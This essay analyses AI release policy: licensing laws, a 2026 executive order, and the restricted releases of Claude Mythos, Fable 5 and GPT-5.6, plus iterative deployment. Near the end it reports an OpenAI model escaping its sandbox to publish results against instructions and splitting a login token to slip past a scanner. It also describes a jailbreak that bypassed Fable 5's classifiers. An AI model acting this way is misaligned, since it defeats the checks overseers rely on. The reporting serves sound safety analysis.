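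SSI's history shows that a company can afford to wait for more than two years if investors trust its founder enough. Few companies could get such terms, and even SSI has faced market pressure: Meta offered to buy it, Sutskever refused, and Gross left for Meta. SSI may not have a finished and profitable model, so it is a poor test of whether anyone would keep one closed. In November 2025, Sutskever thought that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to 20 years away. SSI's restraint has not obviously slowed its competitors, which is what the release formula predicts.

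### What the law requires before release

Rules that apply to every developer could remove the disadvantage of waiting while competitors release their models. *Beware delaying public deployment* summarizes three laws that apply before a model reaches the public.

| Law | Which models it covers | Main requirements before release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, by a developer with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a report on the model's catastrophic risks, the tests, and the part that outside evaluators played |
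| New York's RAISE Act, in force from the start of 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | Trained with more than 10^25 operations, which counts as a "systemic risk" by default | Notify the authorities, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and meet cybersecurity requirements |

None of these laws requires a developer to prove that a model is safe or to wait for a regulator's approval before releasing it. A company that already tests its models thoroughly may lose little time writing up the results. The laws make it harder to skip or hide tests, which should help rivals trust one another, but a company can comply and still release a model that its competitors consider reckless.

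The post's author worried that such laws would delay public release without restraining internal use. This is largely true of the EU's rules, which depend on a model reaching the European market. SB 53 goes somewhat further by requiring large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to send summaries of their assessments to the state's emergency office. But this only requires them to report, so a company can still start using a new model without anyone's permission.

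The state laws also may not last in their present form. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury reported that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

### The executive order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a federal review before release, but made it voluntary. The law firms Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) and Morrison Foerster, in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, describe the procedure:

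1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of hacking ability, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model."
2. A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before offering the model to other trusted partners.
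4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early.

The agencies had until August 1 to design this framework. The order rules out mandatory licensing, and the government's tests are meant to measure how dangerous a model could be, not whether its safeguards work. The order's 30-day review is also much shorter than any recent estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up, so it would leave defenders most of their head start.

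An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). Trump was due to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The companies that find it hard to wait therefore also had a say in how long the government would ask them to wait.

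The events that followed in June were less orderly than the four steps. The government restricted Claude Fable 5 through export controls and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before the framework existed. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI submitted the names of proposed customers and the government gave feedback. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but did not want the process to become the "long-term default."

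Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime." Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained that it had no consistent rules. Without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favor one company over another, and companies would not know what officials required. These criticisms apply to improvised control, and a formal licensing law could fix most of these problems.

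### The case for a license

Under such a law, nobody could release a covered model until a regulator had approved it. The strongest argument for this is that drug makers also profit from reaching the market first, yet they do not generally race to sell untested drugs. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and customers penalize companies in established industries for safety failures. Requiring approval would protect a cautious AI company in the same way, because its rivals would have to wait too.

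Requiring a regulator's approval would also take the decision away from the most optimistic developer. In the example where the model is harmful, with a value of −1, at least one of five developers would wrongly release it 58 percent of the time. A single regulator whose judgment was no better than theirs would wrongly approve it 16 percent of the time. A regulator that saw every company's evidence might do better.

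If a model's true value is +1, the same calculation gives a 16 percent chance that the regulator wrongly blocks it and about a one in 10,000 chance that all five developers wrongly hold it back. Accepting the higher risk of needless delay makes sense when a bad release would do far more damage than the delay would. That is plausible for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but much less plausible for one that flatters its users.

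In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, and Carson Ezell considered rules under which a developer must run a minimum set of experiments and gets a license only if the results are good enough. They concluded that a simple version of these rules would fit frontier models badly because it is hard to say what the product is, nobody can reliably estimate the odds of some harms, the risks can spread beyond the original user, and many parties build and adapt a model. They thought that better tests and experience with other AI rules could help with some of these problems.

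### Developers outside the law

A government can enforce a licensing law only on the developers it can reach. If a law completely stopped three of the five developers in the earlier example, who each release with probability 0.2, the probability of a release would fall from 67 to 36 percent. That is a real improvement, but it is still not safe. If either of the other two developers published its weights, people in the licensing country could download them as easily as anyone else.

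Askell and colleagues also warned that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so countries might compete to offer them looser rules. This worry is weaker for hosted models, because a country with a large market can require a license from every company that wants customers there, wherever its offices are. The threat of losing access to that market would have little effect on a developer that gives its model away, or on criminals who use the model.

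A national license could therefore delay a dangerous ability by at most about as long as foreign open-weight developers take to catch up. Preventing them from releasing it would require an agreement that included China, where the developers of the most capable open-weight models are based. The race model suggests that governments could still reduce the danger without a full agreement by lowering enmity, but building trust also takes time.

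### What a regulator could ask for

Testing is too limited for any company to honestly satisfy a law that demanded proof of safety. Askell and colleagues argue that regulators will be either too strict or too lenient if they cannot measure the risk.

A regulator could instead set conditions that it can check. It could require that several independent red-teaming campaigns have tried and failed to elicit dangerous behavior, using methods already proven on a model known to be dangerous. It could also inspect the security around the weights, and require the developer to monitor use and show that it can withdraw the model quickly. Such a license would certify that the developer had taken specified precautions. The public might mistake it for a guarantee of safety, and a company might do no more than the license required.

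If developers needed a license only before releasing a system to the public, they could still use it internally without one. The Future of Life Institute's proposed law would close that gap, but it would be harder to enforce. An inspector can see that a product has gone on sale but needs access to a company's computers to know what its engineers are running.

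## The restricted releases of 2026: Claude Mythos, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Between April and July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government kept three of the world's most capable models from most people for between a few weeks and about two months. The main worry each time was hacking. The restrictions had smaller aims than holding a model back until it was proven safe, which nobody involved promised to do. There is some evidence of how far each one succeeded.

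| Model | Who restricted it | Who could use it in the meantime | How long the restriction lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Anthropic's staff and selected organizations, about 50 at first | Nine weeks from the announcement on April 7, until Anthropic released a similar model with safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 | The US government, through an export-control order | No customers | June 12 to July 1 |
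| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | A small group of partners | June 26 until some time in July |

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic suspected early in training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Before giving most employees access on February 24, the company spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage internal systems, a step it had never taken before.

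Anthropic later decided not to sell the model, though it wrote in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, would have allowed a general release. The company judged those risks to be low. It thought the risk from new kinds of chemical or biological weapons would have stayed low even if anyone could use the model, but it was quite uncertain about this. It also admitted finding oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do.

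Anthropic held the model back because of its skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic described some of the flaws in detail, and the model had found nearly all of these without human guidance. It had often worked out how to exploit them too.

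Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability soon, and some of them might not be careful with it. It therefore gave the model to organizations that maintain important software so they could find and repair its flaws first. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

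Anthropic also wanted time to build safeguards. It hoped eventually to offer models of this class to everyone, once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try the new filters first on a less dangerous model. It was trying to reduce the danger by repairing the software that an attacker would target and by putting filters between the attacker and the model, without making the model itself any worse at hacking.

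Reactions were mixed. The programmer Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The blogger TheZvi, in *Claude Mythos*, compared the decision with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. OpenAI had a general worry about what text on demand might do, while the fear with Mythos was specifically that a general release would let anyone with a credit card obtain attacks on nearly all the world's software. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing a fantastic PR move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's doubts about Mythos's advantage, described earlier, give him some support.

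### What the partners found and fixed

On May 22 Anthropic published a progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), which said that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

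The reported total rose sharply in October, when The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) relayed Anthropic's claim that Glasswing had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The company's scans of open-source software had found another 5,500, and more than 33,000 of the combined flaws had been rated high or critical so far. Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher because only some partners had answered its survey. These figures count flaws found, not fixed, and rely on what the partners told Anthropic. Schneier had already complained in June that the company was asking for trust instead of releasing details.

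The number of flaws found is also weak evidence that the restriction helped, because Microsoft and Mozilla could have scanned their code just as well if Mythos had been public. The restriction helped only where someone fixed a flaw and the fix reached users before attackers had a model that could find the flaw.

Outsiders can follow repairs only for the open-source software that Anthropic scanned, for which the company keeps a public dashboard of its findings and a ledger of each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has been checking both. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that on November 2 the ledger had 7,349 entries, of which 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. Of the remaining 5,276, Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, had reported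 another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, and had yet to report 193.

By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the flaws they knew about. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity called this a staggering failure and pointed out that maintainers had fixed only 15 more flaws in two months.

The dashboard figures are better. Anthropic (2026) listed 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers, of which 629, or about 12 percent, were "patched upstream." *About this dashboard* defines that phrase as a patch that landed after Anthropic sent its report. Cornelißen (2026) compared the two counts in *Glasswing*, an analysis on KIberblick, and noted that the 629 include patches from maintainers who never answered Anthropic.

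The September dashboard figure, from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), allows a comparison over time.

| Anthropic's open-source findings | Early September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

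The dashboard gained 208 fixes while the ledger gained 15, so repairs had not stalled. The ledger was probably out of date, since Anthropic updates it in occasional large batches. The dashboard's higher figure is more useful to people who run the software, because they need to know whether a patch exists, not how Anthropic has labeled the entry. Even by that figure, seven out of eight reported flaws remain unpatched.

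More than half of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by November entered the ledger after early September, so maintainers may not have had long to work on them. But in May, when maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, Anthropic conceded that the low number reflected a real problem. Finding flaws had become easy, but people still had to confirm each one, report it and write a fix. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

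The quality of the reports also added to maintainers' work. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had nine left to assess. His experience contrasts with Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of its findings are valid, though one project is not a fair sample. Cornelißen explained that this rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had checked, about 17 percent of the total, and that it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as valid.

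Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article came out, so its reply has to be inferred from earlier statements. In October it acknowledged that it had too few people to check findings and launched a scanner that lets maintainers request results and sort through them themselves. It had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that wanted them all at once. Garrity objected that this moves the work onto the volunteers Glasswing had promised to help. That is a fair complaint about the program as a whole, though the maintainers who received the unchecked reports had asked for them.

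Garrity also noted that attackers were known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was overstated. That may be true, but a program that repairs flaws before criminals learn of them would also produce a low number.

Companies that own their code moved much faster. In three weeks, business customers used a security tool running on Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software. Much of the useful repair work therefore didn't require Mythos. Many open-source projects were short of people, and a longer restriction would not have solved that by itself.

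Most of the world had no access during these weeks. In June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Nearly all hospitals, small businesses and independent researchers were still excluded, although they benefit indirectly when Microsoft or Mozilla fixes software they use. Because of one dangerous skill, customers also went without everything else the model could do. The payments company Stripe tested the similar Fable 5 before its release and reported finishing in a day a software conversion that would have taken a team more than two months. That report comes from Anthropic's own launch material, but it gives some idea of what customers were missing.

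### Fable 5 and its filters

In the May report, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos. Eighteen days later, on June 9, it released such a model to the public. Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months and had doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch, so the change of position isn't necessarily suspicious. But it didn't define in either announcement how strong safeguards have to be, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the model was ready.

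Anthropic released the new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with the hacking safeguards removed, went to Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with separate AI systems called classifiers checking each exchange. If a classifier detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model by distillation, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user was told. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

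Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It left this margin because most jailbreaks are narrow, so one that gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only harmless requests, not dangerous ones. The company was most concerned about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one without success, although AISI made some progress toward one in a short trial. Anthropic said from the start that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch the people using them, and it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to help catch them.

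One safeguard made Fable 5 give deliberately worse answers to questions about building powerful AI models, without telling the user. Researchers objected, including some safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported on June 10 that Anthropic had apologized and would make the safeguard visible. Anthropic could have foreseen this objection by consulting a few more outsiders before launch.

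### The export-control order

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone that day. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

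The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. If a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, the company wrote, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models altogether. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

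After two weeks of tests, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. All eight other models Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, attackers could get elsewhere whatever the suspension kept from them.

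There was a reasonable case for a short pause. Officials had a report of a flaw in the safeguards of a new model with exceptional hacking ability, and restoring an interrupted service is easier than repairing a hacked power grid. But this argument better supports a few days of investigation than 19 days without the model. It also doesn't explain why the order depended on nationality, since American criminals could use the same jailbreak.

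### The repair and the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that recognizes the technique in the Amazon report and blocks it in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model's answers are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also said that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong."

The 99 percent figure applies to only one known jailbreak technique. Even for that technique, the protection would be limited without other defenses. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone making 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic relies on monitoring to notice such a person before they succeed.

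The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that in the days after the model came back, users complained that it would not answer basic biology questions and had become more restrictive about code. Anthropic promised to narrow the filters over the following weeks.

The government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Approved defenders in the United States had lost their newest tool for two weeks, and those abroad had lost it for longer. The order was meant to keep a hacking tool from attackers, but during those two weeks it most clearly affected people who were repairing software. These defenders could presumably still use Mythos Preview, which the order did not name.

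The suspension did show how quickly a developer can recall a hosted model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide within hours. The dispute also led Anthropic to promise the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and to start drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
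- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. A scale like this could have given both sides something specific to argue about on June 12. But the companies writing the scale will also be bound by it, so they have a reason to define severe jailbreaks narrowly.

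The government allowed Fable 5 back online in return for a fix to one vulnerability and closer cooperation in future. The model would still be offline if the government had required that nobody could jailbreak it.

### GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still suspended, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, a family of three models named Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on June 26, says that the company had shown the government its plans and that officials asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also says that the government requested the limited release.

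OpenAI did not want such previews to become the norm because they keep the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and people who defend computer systems. It presented this one as the quickest route to a general release and as a temporary measure while the government worked out a regular process under the June executive order.

But OpenAI also had its own reasons for caution. Sol was its best model yet at hacking. Less than 12 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, Sol performed about as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete attack by itself, so OpenAI placed it below the "Critical" level in its safety framework. The company said such tests can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with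 other tools, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for releasing Sol in phases.

Most of the safety work that OpenAI described came before the preview. The company had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Human testers continued during the preview, when OpenAI also wanted to learn whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work. Partners are well placed to answer that question, but they are less useful for finding out whether the safeguards stop criminals, because OpenAI chose partners it trusted.

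OpenAI said on the first day of the preview that it expected a general release within weeks, and it named no result that would change that plan. This resembles its approach to GPT-2 in 2019. The wider release followed in July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, so the public waited five weeks at most. During the preview, partners could use the models only through OpenAI's API and its coding tool Codex. The company planned to add ChatGPT at general release.

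The GPT-5.6 restriction had the smallest downsides of the three, but also the least evidence of benefit. It gave the government a say in who received the model first and gave OpenAI a few more weeks of testing. Unlike Glasswing, it came with no public program for repairing software and no published count of flaws fixed, so there is little evidence that defenders were better prepared in July than in June.

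### Restricting abilities instead of models

Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement for its next model. On September 1 it released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 with fewer safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of the same model. The public no longer had to wait while defenders used the model first, but the public version had some abilities blocked.

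In October Anthropic turned this into a three-tier system for security professionals, who have to apply and prove who they are. Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins and analyzing malicious software. Red Team Access adds authorized attacks on a client's systems. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards and is limited to a small set of verified organizations, including the existing Glasswing members.

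Anthropic compared the lower tiers by testing its model Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks. For an ordinary customer, the safeguards blocked every task at the first request. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards.

The filters therefore give no protection against these attacks once a customer has Red Team Access. Protection then depends on whether Anthropic has vetted the right people and whether they keep their accounts secure, and the unauthorized use of Mythos in April began with a vendor. The tiers do address a weakness of Glasswing, which gave competent security teams no regular way to apply. They also let Anthropic close one account without switching off a model worldwide.

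### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public, did not name the algorithms, and are withholding the methods. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

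This is the best example so far of a benefit from testing a model in private. The models found something important before anyone outside the companies could use them, so the companies could warn defenders first. If the models had already been public, a customer might have made the discovery and sold it.

Keeping the weakness secret does not fix it, though. Mozilla can fix a flaw in Firefox with one patch, but a weak algorithm has to be replaced in every bank, phone and government office that uses it, which can take years. Two companies found the weakness independently, so a third may well find it too now that it knows the weakness exists. The companies have given everyone else a reason to change their cryptography sooner, but nobody knows how much time they have to do it.

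## Releasing early and correcting in use

The main alternative to closed development is iterative deployment, a cycle with five steps:

1. Test the new model and fix the faults that turn up.
2. Release it, usually through hosted access, if it is only modestly more capable than the last one.
3. Monitor how people use it and what harm results.
4. Correct faults by changing the filters, the model or the rules on who may use it.
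5. Add what the public exposed to the tests, and start again with the next model.

Because this cycle includes testing before release, it differs from closed development mainly in when that testing stops. A developer that wants proof of safety has to keep testing until it has that proof, while one using iterative deployment can stop once the remaining faults seem likely to be small and easy to correct.

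### OpenAI's case

OpenAI defended this approach in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023). The company had worked on GPT-4 for more than six months, but said that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. It therefore released models to gradually more people and kept them on its own servers, where it could act on misuse. It also argued that society needs time to adjust to AI and that everyone affected should have a significant say in how it develops. OpenAI conceded that some models might need more than six months of work, and that governments would then have to stop other companies from cutting corners.

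In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI gave another reason. It expected to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, and wanted to learn from weaker systems first so that it would have more than one chance to get things right.

These arguments contain three separate claims:

- Public use reveals faults that laboratories miss.
- Society adapts better to many small steps than to one large one.
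- Experience with weak models helps developers make strong ones safe.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. For example, millions of users could expose every fault in a chatbot without anyone learning how to control a superintelligence.

In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* connected the strategy to a view of how AI progresses. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. If so, earlier models would be useful mainly for practice, and it made sense to treat them with more caution than their abilities seemed to require. OpenAI said this was why it had held back GPT-2. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, and thought the way to make each one safe was to learn from the one before.

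According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a coauthor of its GPT-2 report, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. The record supports him, since the staged release of GPT-2 looks like an early form of iterative deployment. The post makes OpenAI's caution in 2019 look like the result of a mistaken theory, but a company that expects gradual progress can still have good reasons to hold a model back for a few months.

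### Learning from use

There is good evidence that use reveals a model's faults. OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its language models in June 2020, and found that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. Later, ChatGPT users flagged incorrect answers, and OpenAI used these reports as a main source of data for improving GPT-4's accuracy. The public also exposed GPT-4o's flattery within a weekend.

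The results of even a perfect test before release can go out of date. In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy pointed out that people can make a released model more capable without changing its weights, for example by giving it tools or building it into an agent. In one of their fictional scenarios, a company raises its limit on requests per hour after a long period of safe use. The higher limit makes a certain kind of agent practical for the first time, and somebody uses such agents to destabilize a small country's government.

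Developers can also learn from use without a public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company's staff used under monitoring. In an internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the exercise's instructions said to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then published them on GitHub. In another case, a scanner stopped it from using a login token, so it split the token into two pieces and reassembled them later.

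OpenAI's tests before internal deployment had missed these kinds of failure. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

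OpenAI presented this as support for iterative deployment. It does support learning from use, but the users were OpenAI's own staff, so a company committed to closed development could have done the same. A public release adds evidence about people the staff cannot stand in for, such as children, people in a crisis and criminals. Some of that evidence comes from harm to them or their victims.

### Tools for correction

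O'Brien and colleagues divided the corrections a developer can make into five kinds. A developer can combine them, for instance by limiting most customers' access while leaving a hospital's unchanged.

| Kind of correction | Examples | A problem it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on users | Banning an account; serving only approved customers | Misuse by a few identifiable people |
| Limits on frequency | Capping the number of requests per hour | Mass production of misinformation |
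| Restrictions on abilities | Filtering outputs; retraining the model; shortening the text it can take into account | Dangerous biological or chemical designs |
| Restrictions on purpose | Banning high-stakes uses; blocking web access and other tools | An unreliable model in critical infrastructure |
| Shutdown | Withdrawing the model; deleting it | A model that deceives people or seeks power |

Filters and limits can take effect quickly. Retraining takes longer, and the developer then has to test the changed model again. Retraining may also fix less than it appears to, because training a model on people's ratings steers it away from dangerous answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

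Shutting a model down is the most complete correction, but it becomes harder as customers come to depend on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days because it made things up. By then, few customers had built anything on either. If a hospital or power company relies on a model, switching it off can cause harm too, and the developer may lose customers to a less careful rival.

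O'Brien and colleagues therefore wanted developers to decide in advance what evidence would trigger a correction, who would have the authority to order it, and what customers would use in the meantime. Developers would then have to monitor the model, carry out the correction when a trigger occurred, and review the incident before restoring service. The alert that OpenAI's staff dismissed before the attack on Hugging Face shows why triggers and authority matter.

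All five kinds of correction require the developer to control access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues limited their framework to models whose developers keep that control, because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open models. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people who want the dangerous behavior have no reason to switch to it.

Open weights can also make hosted models harder to correct. In another fictional scenario from *Deployment corrections*, people use a leaked model to invent jailbreaks for a competitor's hosted model faster than the competitor can block them. The competitor has to withdraw its model completely.

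### Helping society adapt

Developers can correct models, and everyone else can become harder to harm. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, defined adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability without changing the ability or how widely it spreads. They described three ways to do this, using the example of a criminal who sends AI-written messages to a company's staff to trick them into giving access to its secrets:

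- **Avoidance** makes the misuse harder or more costly. The company can hide its employees' contact details, and governments can threaten punishment.
- **Defense** makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to recognize such messages and let fewer of them open sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after an attempt succeeds. The company can keep false documents among the real ones, so that a thief doesn't know which to trust.

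Bernardi and colleagues argued that adaptation becomes more important as models get cheaper. In 2020, training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Controls on dangerous abilities would eventually have to cover very small developers, perhaps even individuals. Controls also block good uses. A filter on virology may slow a terrorist, but it also hinders students and scientists who study disease.

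To adapt, a society has to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked, then begin again. Early release can help with the first step by showing people what a model does. But the need for adaptation does not imply that models should be released as soon as possible. Bernardi and colleagues recommended staged release to give society more time to adapt, and Project Glasswing was an attempt to adapt while the public had no access to the model.

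Adaptation can also be slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its effects. Bernardi and colleagues warned that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some damage may be permanent. For example, sudden job losses could lead to political instability that is harder to remedy than automation would have been in its early stages.

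Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an August 2026 interview that he had wrongly expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry quickly. Companies and workers instead kept to their habits, according to 凤凰网's Chinese transcript, *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026). He was somewhat glad of this inertia because it makes the transition slower and smoother.

Inertia gives people time to get used to AI, but it also slows their defenses, and criminals usually adapt faster than hospitals. Releasing AI in small steps helps only if people have time to respond between releases, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its successor less than three months apart.

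### Consent

Barrett and Hendrix objected to testing AI on the public partly because passengers do not fly on untested airplanes. Volunteers in a drug trial learn about the risks before agreeing to take part. Chatbot users may know that the chatbot makes mistakes but not that the developer is still using their conversations to find out how safe it is. Others have no choice about being exposed to the risks, such as the victim of an AI-written scam who has never used the model.

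OpenAI answered in 2023 that firsthand experience with AI had helped people join the discussion about it more effectively than they otherwise could have. That is plausible, but giving people a say in later decisions doesn't amount to getting their agreement before release.

In October 2026, Altman said that people should put up with "some bad things happening" for the sake of what AI can do for them (Tangermann, 2026, *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*). He said he would not trade those benefits for a guarantee of no major hacks, scams or other misuse, because he expected people to do far more good than harm with AI. But in the same interview he rejected extreme risks, such as a serious loss of control over AI (Kanchwala, *'Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits'*).

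Altman may be right about the total, but the objection concerns who bears the harm and who decides. A programmer's saved hours do not compensate a stranger who loses their savings. Societies do accept some risks to people who never individually agreed to them, such as the risk cars pose to pedestrians, but they manage those risks through traffic laws, licensing and insurance, which voters can influence. The objection would be weaker if similar public rules governed iterative deployment.

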